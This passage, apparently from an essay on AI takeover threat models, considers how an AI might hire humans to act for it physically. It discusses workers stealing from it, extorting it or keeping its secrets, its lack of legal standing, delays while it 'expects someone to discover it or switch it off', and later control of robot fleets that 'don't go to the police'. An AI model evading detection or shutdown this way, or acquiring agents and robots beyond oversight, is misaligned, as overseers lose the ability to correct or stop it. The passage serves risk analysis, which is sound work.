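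Money solves other problems, because a rich employer can pay agency rents, hire three workers where one might do, pay in advance and write off what they steal. It can also offer years of steady work, which makes dismissal a real threat. But a higher fee attracts impostors along with good workers, and a worker who learns that his employer is rich will ask for more to return a machine or keep a secret. Neither money nor intelligence by itself can give an AI the right to sue. The AI would need a new law, such as one granting the contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, or a person willing to act for it.

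Hiring people also limits how fast an AI can act. It may think far faster than a human manager, but it still has to wait while somebody drives across town, sleeps or lets paint dry. Repeating a failed task costs little money but can add days or weeks each time, and this delay matters most to a system that expects someone to discover it or switch it off.

An AI might not need hired people for long. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies may put AI systems in charge of fleets of robots without being tricked into it, and that the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots will be available. Robots don't demand higher wages or go to the police. But an AI that controlled them would still need people wherever the robots could not yet repair each other.
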